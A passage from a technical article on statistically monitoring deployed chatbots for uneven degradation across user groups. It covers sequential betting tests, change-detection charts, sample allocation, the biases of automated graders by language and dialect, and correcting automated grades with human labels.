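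Each round should use freshly drawn questions and biographies, because reusing a small fixed set would let the gambler bet on answers she had already seen.

The gap may widen only because service improved for everyone else. To rule this out, the operator can run one test for a rise in group g's refusals and another for a wider gap, and wait until both have reached 20. Each test can use the full 5%, because if either part of the claim is false, the test of that part has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20, and the chance that both reach it can be no higher.

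Richter and colleagues did not test user groups, so the figures above are calculations, not experimental results. In the closest experiment, Chugg and colleagues replaced a fair model with an unfair one after 400 rounds. The gap between groups began at zero, so its size was the same as its change. Economists call the change in one group minus the change in another a difference-in-differences. *Real-time Program Evaluation using Anytime-valid Rank Tests* (2025) develops sequential tests for it for evaluating public programmes.

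*Safe Sequential Testing and Effect Estimation in Stratified Count Data* (2023) estimates a treatment's smallest, average and largest effects across subpopulations as data arrive. If a model update is the treatment and user groups are the subpopulations, a clear difference between the smallest and largest effects would be evidence of an uneven change. The paper does not apply the method to a chatbot.

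### Whether a limit was ever broken

A frozen baseline is convenient for testing one update, but an operator running a model for years may prefer to track its error rate against a fixed limit. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2022) introduced a sequential method for this in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*.

They calculate an upper bound on the error rate from a labelled sample collected before release. After release, they keep updating a lower bound on the error rate so far. The alarm goes off when

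lower bound after release > upper bound before release + tolerance.

The chance that the alarm ever goes off falsely is at most δ, the sum of the error probabilities allowed for the two bounds. In simulations with a sample of 1,000 cases, the upper bound was about 2.5 points above the measured error rate, so with a tolerance of 5 points, the alarm needed evidence of a rise of about 7.5 points. In a test with the same tolerance on photographs with added fog, only the thickest fog consistently triggered the alarm, as intended.

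When conditions keep changing, their test checks the running risk, which is the average error rate since monitoring began. A long period with few errors keeps this average low even after the error rate rises. Suppose the limit is 12%, and a chatbot gives wrong answers 10% of the time for two years before the rate jumps to 16%. With steady traffic, the average takes another year to reach the limit, even if the operator knows every rate exactly.

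In *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift*, Timans, Verma and colleagues (2025) instead test whether the current error rate exceeds a limit. Their test multiplies a gambler's wealth by 1 + λ(z − limit), where λ is the size of the bet and z is 1 for an error and 0 otherwise. An alarm is evidence that the rate exceeded the limit at some point, but it doesn't show when this began or whether it is still happening.

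A long good period can slow this test as well. If the gambler always bet 0.3 in the example, she would lose so much over 1,000 conversations at the good rate that she would need about 1,400 at the bad rate to win it back. Timans and colleagues use a more careful rule: she bets nothing while the average error rate is below the limit. This preserves her money, but if the average covers the whole history, she also bets nothing for most of the bad year. As with Chugg and colleagues' game, the bound on the worst-case delay grows with the length of the good period.

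They reduce the delay by looking only at a sliding window of recent cases, and warn that this makes false alarms more likely. The limit on false alarms still holds if the operator uses the window only to set the size of the next bet, because bets may depend on any past data. But if the operator also discards the wealth from before the window, the limit no longer covers the whole time the monitor runs.

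*WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) ranks each new prediction error among the errors on earlier cases. If nothing has changed, every rank is equally likely, and a gambler can't expect to profit by betting on the ranks. If errors grow, high ranks become more common and betting on them becomes profitable, which signals a change. To avoid alarms over a harmless change in the cases, the method reweights the earlier ones to resemble the current ones. In a test on medical spending data, an unweighted version raised unnecessary alarms after such a change and the weighted version did not.

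If a chatbot's users start asking more about network security, this could help the operator tell whether the model got worse at the same questions. However, a corrected version of the paper adds a condition to its main theorem that new cases may depend on which cases came before, but not on their order. One user asking ten similar questions in a row would violate this condition.

None of these three papers reports results for separate user groups in its main experiments. Those experiments cover images, naval turbines and tabular data such as bicycle rentals. Prinster and colleagues leave large language models to future work.

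### Restarts and cumulative-sum charts

To detect when a change began, the gambler has to be able to forget. A cumulative-sum chart (CUSUM) does this by topping her wealth up to 1 whenever it has fallen below that. If L is the payoff factor for round n, such as 1 + λZ, then

W(n) = L(n) × max[W(n−1), 1].

The Shiryaev–Roberts procedure instead gives the gambler one new unit of money every round, so it uses W(n−1) + 1 in place of the maximum. This is the same as starting a new gambler every round and adding up all their fortunes. *E-detectors* (Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo, 2022) extends both procedures to data whose distribution is unknown.

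Here is how the three versions do with a constant bet of 0.5, if the gambler loses three of the first four rounds and a change then makes her win:

| Round | Outcome | Single continuing bet | CUSUM | Shiryaev–Roberts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | −1 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| 3 | +1 | 0.38 | 1.50 | 2.63 |
| 4 | −1 | 0.19 | 0.75 | 1.81 |
| 5 | +1 | 0.28 | 1.50 | 4.22 |
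| 6 | +1 | 0.42 | 2.25 | 7.83 |
| 7 | +1 | 0.63 | 3.38 | 13.24 |
| 8 | +1 | 0.95 | 5.06 | 21.36 |

After four wins in a row, the continuing bet has still not recovered its losses. The CUSUM chart last topped up the gambler's money before round 5, which also gives a rough estimate of when the change began. An operator could compare that date with its release log. In August 2025, this comparison might have helped Anthropic find the traffic change that made its routing fault worse.

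Shiryaev–Roberts wealth has already passed 20, but that threshold no longer carries the same guarantee. The gambler keeps receiving new money, so her fortune will eventually become large even in a fair game. The usual guarantee for these charts is therefore about the average run length, which is the average time until a false alarm. By round n she has received n units, and fair bets can't increase that total on average. If the alarm requires a fortune of b, the average time to a false alarm must therefore be at least b rounds. CUSUM wealth never exceeds Shiryaev–Roberts wealth, so CUSUM has the same guarantee.

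This is a much weaker guarantee than limiting the chance of ever raising a false alarm to 5%. Ramdas (2026) points out in *Universality of e-detectors for ARL control* that a monitor can meet it and still be certain to raise a false alarm eventually. The average can also be misleading. If half of all monitors gave a false alarm in their first week and the other half after 20 years, the average would be about ten years. Ramdas proves that this can't happen with charts like those of Shin and colleagues, because their chance of a false alarm by round t is at most t/b.

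With 2,000 rounds a year, a threshold of 20,000 keeps false alarms at least ten years apart on average, and the chance of one in the first year is at most 10%. The least expensive test of the change in the gap would then need about 890 rounds to detect a change instead of 270, but that number would be roughly the same whether the change came in the first month or the fifth year. Monitoring 19 groups at that pace lowers the guaranteed average time between false alarms across the whole set to about six months. Raising each group's threshold to 380,000 restores the ten-year average but lengthens detection to about 1,150 rounds.

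Shin and colleagues illustrate the method with the Cleveland Cavaliers basketball team. They looked for a rise in the average points margin from −1 or less to more than 1, with at least 1,000 games between false alarms on average. The chart detected an improvement during the 2014–15 season, the first after LeBron James returned.

Prinster and colleagues compared continuing tests with restarted ones on three datasets. The table gives the average number of cases between a harmful change and the alarm, using the weighted predictions:

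| Data | Podkopaev and Ramdas, continuing | WATCH, continuing | Podkopaev and Ramdas, restarted | WATCH, restarted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical spending | 537 | 116 | 111 | 102 |
| Bicycle rentals | 603 | 190 | 154 | 156 |
| Superconductors | 803 | 173 | 193 | 143 |

Restarting cut the delay of Podkopaev and Ramdas's method by about three-quarters, which fits the idea that its history was slowing it down. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the continuing tests had a 1% limit on ever giving a false alarm, while the restarted ones allowed one every 20,000 cases on average. With restarts, WATCH was clearly faster only on the superconductor data, although the paper claims a significant general advantage.

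Operators can also limit the chance of a false alarm within any moving window, such as 30 days, using the method in *Sequential Control of False Positives in Online Change Point Detection* (2026). This guarantee may suit a team with a fixed number of people to investigate alarms better than one about an average over ten years.

An operator that knows when something changed can start a new test for every group on that date, so that earlier data don't slow detection. Each new test can raise a false alarm, and 20 updates a year at 5% each would allow about one a year. Outside customers often don't know the dates. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) describes a cheap way to look for them by requesting the probabilities of a single token. The researchers checked 189 model services from ten providers every hour for more than four months. A jump in those probabilities gives a customer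 a date from which to start comparing groups, though it doesn't show that anyone's answers got worse.

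## Choosing which conversations people should check

Tests on live conversations need human-checked outcomes, but reviewers can read only a tiny share of a chatbot's traffic. The operator has to decide how many conversations to take from each group, how far to trust an automated grader with the rest, and whether to use early results to choose which conversations reviewers read next.

### Dividing the checks among groups

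In a simple random sample, every conversation has the same chance of selection. For the chatbot with one large user group and nineteen small ones, a weekly random sample of 2,000 would include about 40 conversations from each small group, give or take six. A stratified sample fixes the number of conversations from each group in advance, and reviewers draw them at random within the group.

If small groups supply more of the sample than of the traffic, the raw average no longer describes the whole system. The remedy is to weight each group's rate by its share of traffic, W(g):

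overall rate = Σ W(g) × rate in group g

Suppose reviewers check 480 conversations from one large group and 80 from each of 19 small groups, and the false refusal rate is 4% in the large group and 8% in the small ones. The raw average is 7.0%, because 76% of the sample comes from the small groups. Weighting each group by its share of all conversations gives the correct average of 5.5%.

The standard way to choose the numbers is Neyman allocation, after the statistician Jerzy Neyman. It makes the overall rate as precise as possible for a given number of checks by setting

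n(g) proportional to W(g) × S(g), with S(g) = √(p(g)(1 − p(g))).

S(g) measures how much outcomes vary within the group, so large groups and variable groups get more checks.

This rule works poorly for monitoring small groups. If every group has a false refusal rate of 4%, each small group gets 40 checks, the same as in a random sample. If the rate doubles in one small group, that group gets only 55. The rule adds so few checks because an error of ten points in that group's rate would shift the overall rate by just 0.2 points.

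This table compares three ways to divide 2,000 checks when every group's true rate is 4%. The last three columns give standard errors in percentage points:

| Allocation | Large group | Each small group | Overall rate | A small group's rate | Gap between a small group and the large one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| By traffic (Neyman) | 1,240 | 40 | 0.44 | 3.10 | 3.15 |
| Compromise | 480 | 80 | 0.59 | 2.19 | 2.37 |
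| Equal | 100 | 100 | 1.23 | 1.96 | 2.77 |

The compromise doubles the checks on every small group and makes the estimate of the overall rate only moderately less precise. With 80 checks, an alarm set at eight or more false refusals would have a 1.5% chance of a false alarm each week and a 31% chance of catching a doubling of the false-refusal rate. The five-in-40 rule has a 2.1% chance of a false alarm and a 21% chance of catching a doubling. Equal allocation measures the gaps between the large group and the small ones less precisely than the compromise, because the large group's sampling error enters all nineteen comparisons. If outcomes vary equally in every group, these gaps are measured most precisely when the large group gets √19, or about 4.4, times as many checks as each small one.

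The operator can also stratify within a group. Suppose a filter flags 10% of a group's conversations as possible refusals. Reviewers would judge 39% of the flagged conversations to be false refusals, and 0.1% of the others, so the group's overall rate is 4%. Neyman's rule then assigns about 50 of the group's 80 checks to the flagged conversations, which cuts the standard error from 2.2 points to 0.9. A simple random sample would need more than 500 checks to match that.

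Like a list of refusal phrases, a filter may miss new kinds of refusal that an update introduces. If the false refusal rate among unflagged conversations then rose to 3%, the 30 checks of those conversations would still find no false refusals 40% of the time. Filters also differ in how well they handle a language. *AfriGuard* (2026) compared two refusal detectors on answers in ten African languages, and the team's own detector found more refusals than the standard one. This may be partly because it could read longer answers without cutting them off.

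### How automated graders err by language and dialect

An automated grader can read every conversation, but its mistakes may mostly affect particular groups. Researchers have rarely checked this. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings* (2026) found 650 papers on language models as graders in a large archive of language research. Only 33 used graders in multilingual settings or for low-resource languages (those with little training data).

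Measured grading errors are large enough to matter for a monitor. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) reports a human check of GPT-4o-mini's refusal labels on 600 answers in low-resource languages. The human checkers disagreed with 45 labels, and in 32 of those cases only the grader had called the answer a refusal. If the other 13 were refusals that the grader missed, it overstated the refusal rate by 19 in 600, or about three points, compared with the four-point rise in the running example.

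*CulturalRiddles* (2026) tested newer models on riddles from many communities. Agreement between graders and people, measured by kappa (1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance), ranged from 0.65 for Swahili to 0.98 for Belarusian and Catalan. People also disagreed among themselves, with a kappa of only 0.59 for Ukrainian, so human verdicts are an imperfect standard too.

On the riddles, people disagreed more often about answers that split the graders, so those answers are good candidates for a second reviewer. But the graders shared about two-thirds of their errors, so reviewers who read only the disputed answers would miss most of the mistakes. The graders were also lenient towards the strongest models. Both accepted 9.0% of the answers from Gemini 3.1 Pro that people had rejected. If an operator switches to a stronger model, some of the measured improvement may come from this leniency.

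Graders' errors vary too much in direction for one correction to work in every case. According to the survey of multilingual grading, graders often overestimate quality in low-resource languages. But in *AFRILANGTUTOR* (2026), native speakers of ten African languages generally scored tutoring answers higher than GPT-5.2 did, and the gaps were larger for Yoruba and Zulu.

Dialect and writing style can also affect automated scores. Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025), in *Rejected Dialects*, studied reward models, which score answers during a chatbot's training. These models matched human preferences about 4% less accurately on texts in African American Language than on texts in mainstream English. In *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), automated graders scored essays with informal or non-native phrasing below the human scores. *The Dialect Tax* (2026) found that the dialect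 each tested reward model preferred depended on the topic. A correction for dialect bias based on homework questions might therefore be wrong for medical ones.

Two studies found no such weakness, but under easy conditions. In *SomaliBench Eval* (2026), a native speaker agreed with the grader on all 74 Somali answers checked, but the paper cautions that most were easy to classify because they were either formulaic refusals or plainly incoherent. *M-GATE* (2026) reports that agreement between graders and people was no weaker for low-resource languages, but its graders saw only English text that had been translated into the other language and back, so they couldn't judge whether an answer was clumsy or rude in that language.

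### Correcting automated grades with a few human ones

Prediction-powered inference combines many automated grades with a few human ones. Its simplest form is

corrected rate = automated rate + average of (human verdict − automated verdict).

The automated rate comes from all the conversations the grader has scored. The second term is the grader's average error on a random sample that people have also checked.

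Suppose a grader reads all 20,000 weekly conversations from users who write in Swahili. It catches only 60% of the false refusals and wrongly flags 5% of the other conversations. If the true rate is 8%, the automated rate is 0.08 × 60% + 0.92 × 5%, or 9.4%. People then check 400 of the conversations at random:

| | Grader says false refusal | Grader says no false refusal | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
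| Person says false refusal | 19 | 13 | 32 |
| Person says no false refusal | 18 | 350 | 368 |

The grader flagged 37 conversations and the reviewers found 32 false refusals. The average error is (32 − 37)/400, or −1.25 points, so the corrected rate is 9.4% − 1.25 points, or about 8.2%.

The correction removes the bias, but it may not make the estimate more precise. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the variance, which in simpler notation is

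A(1 − A)/N + (d − b²)/n.

A is the automated rate, N is the number of conversations the grader reads, n is the number people check, d is the share on which the person and the grader disagree, and b is the grader's average error. The first term is tiny when N is 20,000. The second term depends on how often the grader is wrong in either direction, even if its mistakes cancel out on average.

In the example, the person and the grader disagree on 7.8% of conversations, which is almost as many as there are false refusals. The corrected rate has a standard error of 1.41 points, compared with 1.36 if the operator used only the 400 human verdicts.

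A refinement called PPI++ avoids this loss by multiplying both automated terms by a weight λ. With λ = 0 the estimate ignores the grader, and with λ = 1 it is the simple version above. The best weight depends on how closely the grader's verdicts follow the human ones. This table compares the Swahili example with a language that the grader reads well, again with a true rate of 8% and 400 human checks:

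| | Grader reads the language well | Grader misreads the language |
|---|---|---|
| False refusals caught | 90% | 60% |
| Other conversations wrongly flagged | 1% | 5% |
| Squared correlation with human verdicts | 0.78 | 0.26 |
| Standard error, human checks alone | 1.36 points | 1.36 points |
| Standard error, simple correction | 0.68 points | 1.41 points |
| Standard error, best weight | 0.66 points | 1.17 points |

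In *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, Arawjo (2026) recommends a squared correlation of at least 0.4 and considers a grader below 0.2 too poor to use. The Swahili grader falls between these thresholds. If the true rate of false refusals were 4%, its squared correlation would be 0.17, because it would raise two false flags for every false refusal it caught.

The correction therefore helps least in groups whose language the grader misreads. Even with the best weight, the Swahili group needs about three times as many human checks as the other group for the same precision. If an operator gives every small group the same number of checks, the estimates will be least precise for the groups whose automated grades are least trustworthy.

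A poor grader can still help decide which conversations people read. With the Swahili grader and a true rate of 4%, using its grades to correct the estimate makes each human check about as informative as 1.2 ordinary checks. Splitting conversations into flagged and unflagged groups, and dividing the checks between them by Neyman's rule, raises that to about 1.6.

### Why every group needs its own correction

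Estimating one correction from the whole sample saves money, but it can leave a false gap between groups. Suppose the true false refusal rate is 4% in every group, and Swahili conversations are 2% of the traffic. The automated grader overstates the rate for every group, but most for Swahili, reporting 7.2% for Swahili and 4.6% for everyone else. Its average error over all traffic is about 0.65 points, nearly all of it from the other groups because they make up 98% of the traffic. Subtracting that from both rates gives 6.55% for Swahili and 3.95% for the others, a gap of 2.6 points when the true rates are equal.

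With 20,000 automated grades, that false gap would be about 14 standard errors wide, so it would look overwhelmingly significant in an ordinary test. Arawjo warns researchers never to run significance tests directly on automated grades. In one of his demonstrations, a real grader was in "substantial agreement" with people, but using it would still have led a researcher to publish a false finding. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, likewise found that graders can be reliable overall but agree with people better for some gender groups than for others.

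A shared correction also hides part of a real change. If false refusals among Swahili users double from 4% to 8%, the automated rate rises from 7.2% to 9.4%. The shared correction barely changes, so the monitor would report a rise of 2.2 points instead of four.

Even a correction from the right group goes out of date when the true rate changes. The average correction for the Swahili grader is −3.2 points when the true rate is 4% but −1.4 points when it is 8%. Applying the correction measured before the update to grades from after it would give 6.2% instead of 8%. The human checks therefore have to come from the same group and period as the automated grades they correct.

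The Rogan–Gladen formula, from epidemiology, seems to offer a way round this. It uses the grader's sensitivity (the share of false refusals it catches) and specificity (the share of other conversations it correctly leaves unflagged):

corrected rate = (automated rate + specificity − 1)/(sensitivity + specificity − 1).

For the Swahili group after the update, this gives (9.4% − 5%)/(60% − 5%) = 8%. The operator could measure sensitivity and specificity once and reuse them, as long as neither changes.

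Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows that a grader's error rates may change with the model being graded. On a set of biology questions, the denominator of the correction formula, which measures the grader's quality, was 0.53 for one grader on answers from Qwen 2.5 but only 0.18 on answers from Gemma 3. In the case study, using the same correction for both models gave high confidence that the less accurate one was more accurate. An operator who replaces a chatbot's model but relies on the old error rates could similarly mistake a decline for an improvement.

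*A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* (2026) proposes correcting the grader for many listed groups at once by adjusting its stated confidence until the average error is close to zero in every group and at every level of confidence. This uses the labels more efficiently, but each group still needs some. Arawjo's software does not calculate a correction from fewer than 15 human labels, partly because earlier work found that the method does poorly with very few. Even 80 labels would include only about three false refusals if the false refusal rate were 4%. An operator can pool several weeks of labels from the same group, but should start again after an update to the chatbot or the grader.

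### Using the correction in a continuous monitor

*Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) adds prediction-powered estimates to the alarm of Podkopaev and Ramdas, which depends on a lower bound on the average error rate since release. These corrected estimates vary less than estimates from human labels alone, so the bound can rise sooner.

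At each step, their monitor received one case with a true label and 15 that only the grader had labelled. They allowed a 25% chance of ever raising a false alarm. In one experiment, the monitored system was Qwen2-VL-2B, a small language model, answering questions from several standard tests. From step 200 they added questions that a larger model had got wrong, and the average error rate passed the permitted level at step 280. The new monitor raised its alarm at about step 500, and a monitor using only the true labels raised its alarm at about step 530.

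The correction therefore cut the delay from 250 steps to 220 (12%). The benefit depended on the grader. With a fixed weight on the automated labels, the alarm came, on average, at step 528 with the weakest grader and at step 461 with the strongest, GPT-4.1. Learning the weight from earlier data brought the averages forward to 509 and 450. The false alarm rate stayed below its limit throughout.

The gain is modest partly because the corrected estimates can fall below zero or rise above one. The bound has to allow for this wider range, which slows detection and offsets some of the benefit of the extra data. In a test on images with gradually increasing noise, the alarm came at about step 760 instead of 800. A third method, which used no true labels after release, gave no alarm during the test.

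These experiments did not follow user groups. An operator could run a separate monitor for each group, with human labels from that group, but it would be slow. When the researchers deliberately added questions the model could not answer, the delay was 220 steps, which is almost three weeks at 80 human checks a week. GLIDE's *Monitors*, a guide to software that implements the method, suggests averaging only the most recent batches to avoid the extra delay after a long stable period, though its proof of the false alarm limit covers only the full average.

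The method also requires reviewers to label a random sample of the conversations the grader scores. If they label only conversations that users complained about, they will measure the grader's error on those conversations, and the correction would be wrong for the rest.

### Letting earlier results choose the next group

Stratified sampling spends most of its checks on groups in which nothing is wrong. An adaptive audit moves towards trouble as it finds it. The audits designed by Zhou and colleagues do this while keeping a strict limit on false alarms, by testing two opposed hypotheses:

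- The system's hypothesis is that every group above a minimum size performs at least as well as a chosen threshold.
- The auditor's hypothesis is that, from some point within a fixed budget of checks, every group the auditor picks will be below that threshold.

The system fails the audit if its hypothesis is rejected and passes if the auditor's is rejected. A bad auditor can miss a real fault, so the two hypotheses are not exact opposites. Zhou and colleagues prove that they become opposites as the budget grows, but only if the auditor's strategy is certain to find a failing group eventually whenever one exists.

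The evidence against the system is an e-process, the same kind of betting wealth as before. The auditor picks a group, predicts how often the system will be right in it, and draws a case from it at random. Wealth is then multiplied by

probability of the result under the auditor's prediction / probability of the result at the threshold.

Suppose the threshold is 83% correct answers and the auditor predicts 60%. A wrong answer multiplies the auditor's wealth by 0.40/0.17, or 2.35, and a right answer multiplies it by 0.60/0.83, or 0.72. If every group meets the threshold, no choice of groups increases the wealth on average, so the auditor can use all earlier results to choose the next group. The system fails the audit when the wealth reaches 20.

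In the first experiment, the team simulated right and wrong answers to 448 graduate-level science questions. The fault was in chemistry, which supplied 42% of the questions. Accuracy in chemistry ranged from 25–40% in the worst version to 60–77% in the mildest, against a threshold of 85%. A small set of neural networks, updated after each result, predicted which questions were likely to be answered wrongly, and the auditor sampled those. This found the fault much more often than sampling evenly across known groups. An auditor who knew where the fault was could confirm it with 15 to 25 observations.

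The most successful version of the test learned how much to bet and spread its stake over many possible starting dates, so an auditor who needs time to find a weak group still has money left to bet after finding it.

The second experiment audited a language-model pipeline that extracts social information from clinical notes, in 28 categories such as housing, substance use and family contacts. Human experts had labelled 81 notes for every category, which gave 2,268 comparisons, and the pipeline agreed with them on 88%. The team set the threshold at 83% and ran the audit 40 times, with at most 400 comparisons each time. The auditor began with 20 random comparisons and then selected the rest. It learned to sample the less accurate categories more often, with a correlation of −0.84 between accuracy and sampling frequency. The version of the test that had done best in the simulations again detected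 the failure most often. Only an auditor given the weak categories in advance detected it faster.

The failures were fairly easy to find, though. Eleven of the 28 categories were below the threshold, so an auditor choosing a category at random would have picked a failing one 39% of the time. The weakest categories were also far below it. The pipeline agreed with the experts only 58% of the time on whether a patient was high-priority. An auditor who sampled only that category and bet well would need about 18 observations on average. For mental health, where agreement was 79%, the auditor would need about 560, more than the audit allowed.

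### What twenty observations can establish

If an audit rejects the system's hypothesis after 20 observations, the result is as valid as one based on thousands, because the chance of a false alarm is at most 5% in both cases. The rejection shows that at least one group above the minimum size performs below the threshold. It doesn't identify the group, since the auditor may have won money on several, or reliably estimate how far below the threshold the group is. The clinical audit compared categories of information, not groups of patients, and tested only one version of the pipeline, so it provides no evidence about whether performance had changed or was worse for some patients than for others.

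Without a minimum size, a single badly handled conversation could count as a failing group. Zhou and colleagues set the minimum at 5% of cases, but their definition counts any set of cases that large as a group, even if the cases have nothing in common. Suppose a chatbot always refuses the same 4% of harmless questions, whoever asks. Those questions plus another 1% of traffic make a group of the minimum size with a false refusal rate of 80%. The chatbot would fail an audit with a 10% limit on false refusals, even though it treats all its users alike.

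An operator who cares about user groups should therefore list in advance the groups the audit may check. The audit then needs no minimum group size and can include groups with 2% of the traffic. A single auditor who moves between all nineteen small groups also needs a wealth of only 20, compared with 380 when each group has its own gambler. If the operator tolerates a 4% false refusal rate and one group's rate is 8%, an auditor who starts in that group needs about 185 conversations on average to reach a wealth of 20.

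The search takes many conversations when the fault is this small. If the auditor makes the same bets in a group that is still at 4%, she slowly loses money, and for every 100 conversations she reads there, she has to read about 80 more in the affected group to make up the loss. She may also have to read a few hundred conversations before she can tell which group is affected. Adaptive audits are better suited to severe failures in a few groups than to a rise from 4% to 8% in one group out of nineteen.

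To detect uneven degradation, the operator would have to change what the audit scores, for example by running the old and new versions on the same conversations and betting on the change in the gap. Auditors who invent test cases, as with simulated users, can't know how common those cases are in real traffic, so the group in which they find a fault may be smaller than the minimum size.

### Searching for groups that nobody has named

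Most monitors track a short list of groups, so they may miss a decline that affects a combination of attributes nobody thought to include. Earlier methods searched all combinations of recorded attributes for such groups.

*An Efficient Framework for Monitoring Subgroup Performance of Machine Learning Systems* (Ha, 2022) uses Bayesian optimisation to search for the group in which a model performs worst. The method predicts each untested group's performance from the groups already tested and picks the most promising one to test next. On census data, with groups defined by age, race, gender and family relationship, it found the worst group after about 100 tests, while random search took much longer. But each test requires labelled cases from the group. At 100 conversations per test, the search would take 10,000 human checks, which is the example's entire budget for five weeks. With so few cases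 per group, the group that appears worst may also appear so only by chance.

*Detecting Interpretable Subgroup Drifts* (Giobergia, Pastor and colleagues, 2024) describes DriftInspector, a program that tracks changes in each group's accuracy over time. It lists every combination of attributes that covers at least 1% of the training data, which gave 192,099 overlapping groups in one census dataset. It then compares each group's accuracy in a recent window with its accuracy in an earlier one and raises an alarm if any difference is large enough relative to its uncertainty.

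To test DriftInspector, the researchers altered the data for one randomly chosen group at a time. On the census data, it missed 15% of these changes, while a standard detector that monitored only overall accuracy missed 25%. DriftInspector gave false alarms in 1.6% of the runs with no change. Its advantage was greatest when the affected group was small.

The program is better at finding the right area than the exact group. In one test on photographs of faces, the altered group ranked 17th, behind many of its own subsets. For a chatbot, the greater obstacle is that the program needs a label for every incoming case. Its census windows each held about 4,000 labelled cases, twice the example's weekly budget, and a group with 1% of the data would have about 40 of them. The alarm threshold was a fixed number that worked well in these tests, but it doesn't limit the chance of a false alarm over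 a year of repeated checks.

Both methods require recorded attributes, so neither would have found the Claude Code users who returned after an hour's break unless somebody had logged their idle time. The methods are most useful for suggesting which groups to investigate. The operator should then test a suspected group on new conversations, because the group was picked for its poor results in the original ones, and testing on those again would be biased towards confirming the problem.

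### Keeping a random sample

The main objection to targeted checks is that they can't show how the system ordinarily performs. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that their own audits look for difficult cases and so can't be used to estimate performance, either on average or for a particular group. Weighting solves this problem for a stratified sample, because the operator knows each conversation's chance of selection, but not for conversations a reviewer picks on a hunch, because those chances are unknown.

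Even a simple adaptive rule can bias the estimates. Suppose the true rate of false refusals in a group is 4%, and reviewers check 40 random conversations from that group each week, then another 160 if they find four or more false refusals. The extra checks tend to correct the estimate when the first 40 contain unusually many false refusals by chance, but there are no extra checks when they contain unusually few. As a result, weekly estimates based on all the conversations checked average 3.6% over many weeks. Estimates based on only the first 40 would average 4%, because the size of that sample never depends on the results.

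The operator can avoid this by fixing the size of a random sample in advance and using the remaining checks for targeted work. With 2,000 checks a week, half could go to a stratified random sample of 240 conversations from the large group and 40 from each small one. Each small group would get as many random checks as if all 2,000 were spread in proportion to traffic, but the standard error of the overall rate would be 0.83 percentage points instead of 0.44. The random sample would supply the unbiased labels needed to correct the automated grader, and it would include groups where nobody suspects a problem.

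Complaints, shrunk estimates, automated grades or an adaptive search could guide the other 1,000 checks. Splitting these checks among five suspected groups would give each group 200 new conversations in one week, slightly more than the 190 that a single planned test needs to detect a doubling from a known rate of 4%. With only its 40 random checks a week, a group would take nearly five weeks to reach 190.

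## The three methods applied to the same small group

A chatbot has twenty user groups. One accounts for 62% of the traffic and the other nineteen for 2% each. In every group, 4% of conversations end in a false refusal, until an update doubles the rate to 8% in one of the small groups. People check 2,000 random conversations a week, about 40 of which come from that group.

The results for this example are calculations, not published findings. They initially assume that conversations are independent, every grade is correct and the operator knows the old rate.

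### Estimating the group's rate

Suppose that in the five weeks after the update, reviewers find 16 false refusals in 200 conversations from the affected group, which is the average number at a rate of 8%. Hierarchical shrinkage combines this raw rate with the average for all groups, as if the operator had added k imaginary conversations with a 4% refusal rate. If the groups' true rates have a standard deviation of 1 percentage point, then

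k = 0.04 × 0.96/0.01² − 1 = 383,

estimate = (0.04 × 383 + 16)/(383 + 200) ≈ 5.4%.

If the standard deviation is 3 points, then

k = 0.04 × 0.96/0.03² − 1 ≈ 42,

estimate = (0.04 × 42 + 16)/(42 + 200) ≈ 7.3%.

An alarm set at 6% would go off in the second case but not in the first, although the 16 refusals are the same. The table shows how such an alarm performs after 200 conversations:

| Assumed standard deviation between groups | Refusals needed for an alarm | Chance of catching the doubling | Chance of a false alarm |
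|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 20 | 18% | 0.02% |
| 3 points | 13 | 82% | 6% |
| No shrinkage | 12 | 88% | 11% |

With the 1-point assumption, the estimate takes about 383 conversations to reach 6% on average, or almost ten weeks.

Unfortunately, 1 point is a realistic value. After the update, nineteen groups are at 4% and one is at 8%, so the true rates have a standard deviation of only 0.87 points. An operator who estimated this spread from current data would conclude that the groups hardly differ, and would shrink the estimate for the 8% group toward the average.

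The operator can compensate by lowering the alarm level. With the 1-point assumption, an alarm set at 4.8% would also go off at 13 refusals. So it is better to choose the alarm level by its false alarm rate than to compare a shrunk estimate with a tolerance meant for true rates.

An alarm based on the probability that the group's true rate exceeds 6% has the same problem, because that probability is about 24% under the 1-point assumption and 78% under the 3-point one.

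### Betting that the rate has doubled

In the sequential test, a gambler bets that the group's rate is 8% instead of 4%. Each false refusal multiplies her wealth by 0.08/0.04, or 2, and each other outcome multiplies it by 0.92/0.96, or about 0.96. If the rate really is 8%, the logarithm of her wealth grows by an average of

0.08 × ln(2) + 0.92 × ln(0.92/0.96) ≈ 0.0163 per conversation.

Reaching 20, the threshold for a 5% limit on false alarms, takes about ln(20)/0.0163 = 184 conversations, or 4.6 weeks at 40 conversations a week. The standard deviation of the wait is about four weeks.

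If the operator runs the same test on all twenty groups and still wants at most a 5% chance of any false alarm, the threshold rises to 400. Reaching it takes about 368 conversations, or 9.2 weeks. With 16 refusals in the first 200 conversations, her wealth would be about 26, which is enough for an alarm if she tests only this group but not if she tests all twenty.

These waits assume that the bet starts on the day of the update. If it has already run for 50 good weeks, or 2,000 conversations, at a rate of 4%, the logarithm of the gambler's wealth has fallen by about 0.0131 per conversation, or 26.3 in total. Winning that back takes 26.3/0.0163, or about 1,610 conversations, which adds 40 weeks to the wait.

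Starting new bets avoids most of this delay, but the operator has to accept either a weaker guarantee or a higher threshold. *Multiple testing in multi-stream sequential change detection* (Dandapanthula and Ramdas, 2025) describes one way to keep the lifetime limit on false alarms. The operator starts a new bet every week and gives the one in week j 1/(j(j + 1)) of the original stake. These shares add up to 1, so the total risked never exceeds the original stake. A bet that starts in week 51 gets only 1/2,652 of the stake, but it carries no losses from earlier weeks.

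The table compares four choices when the fault begins after 50 good weeks:

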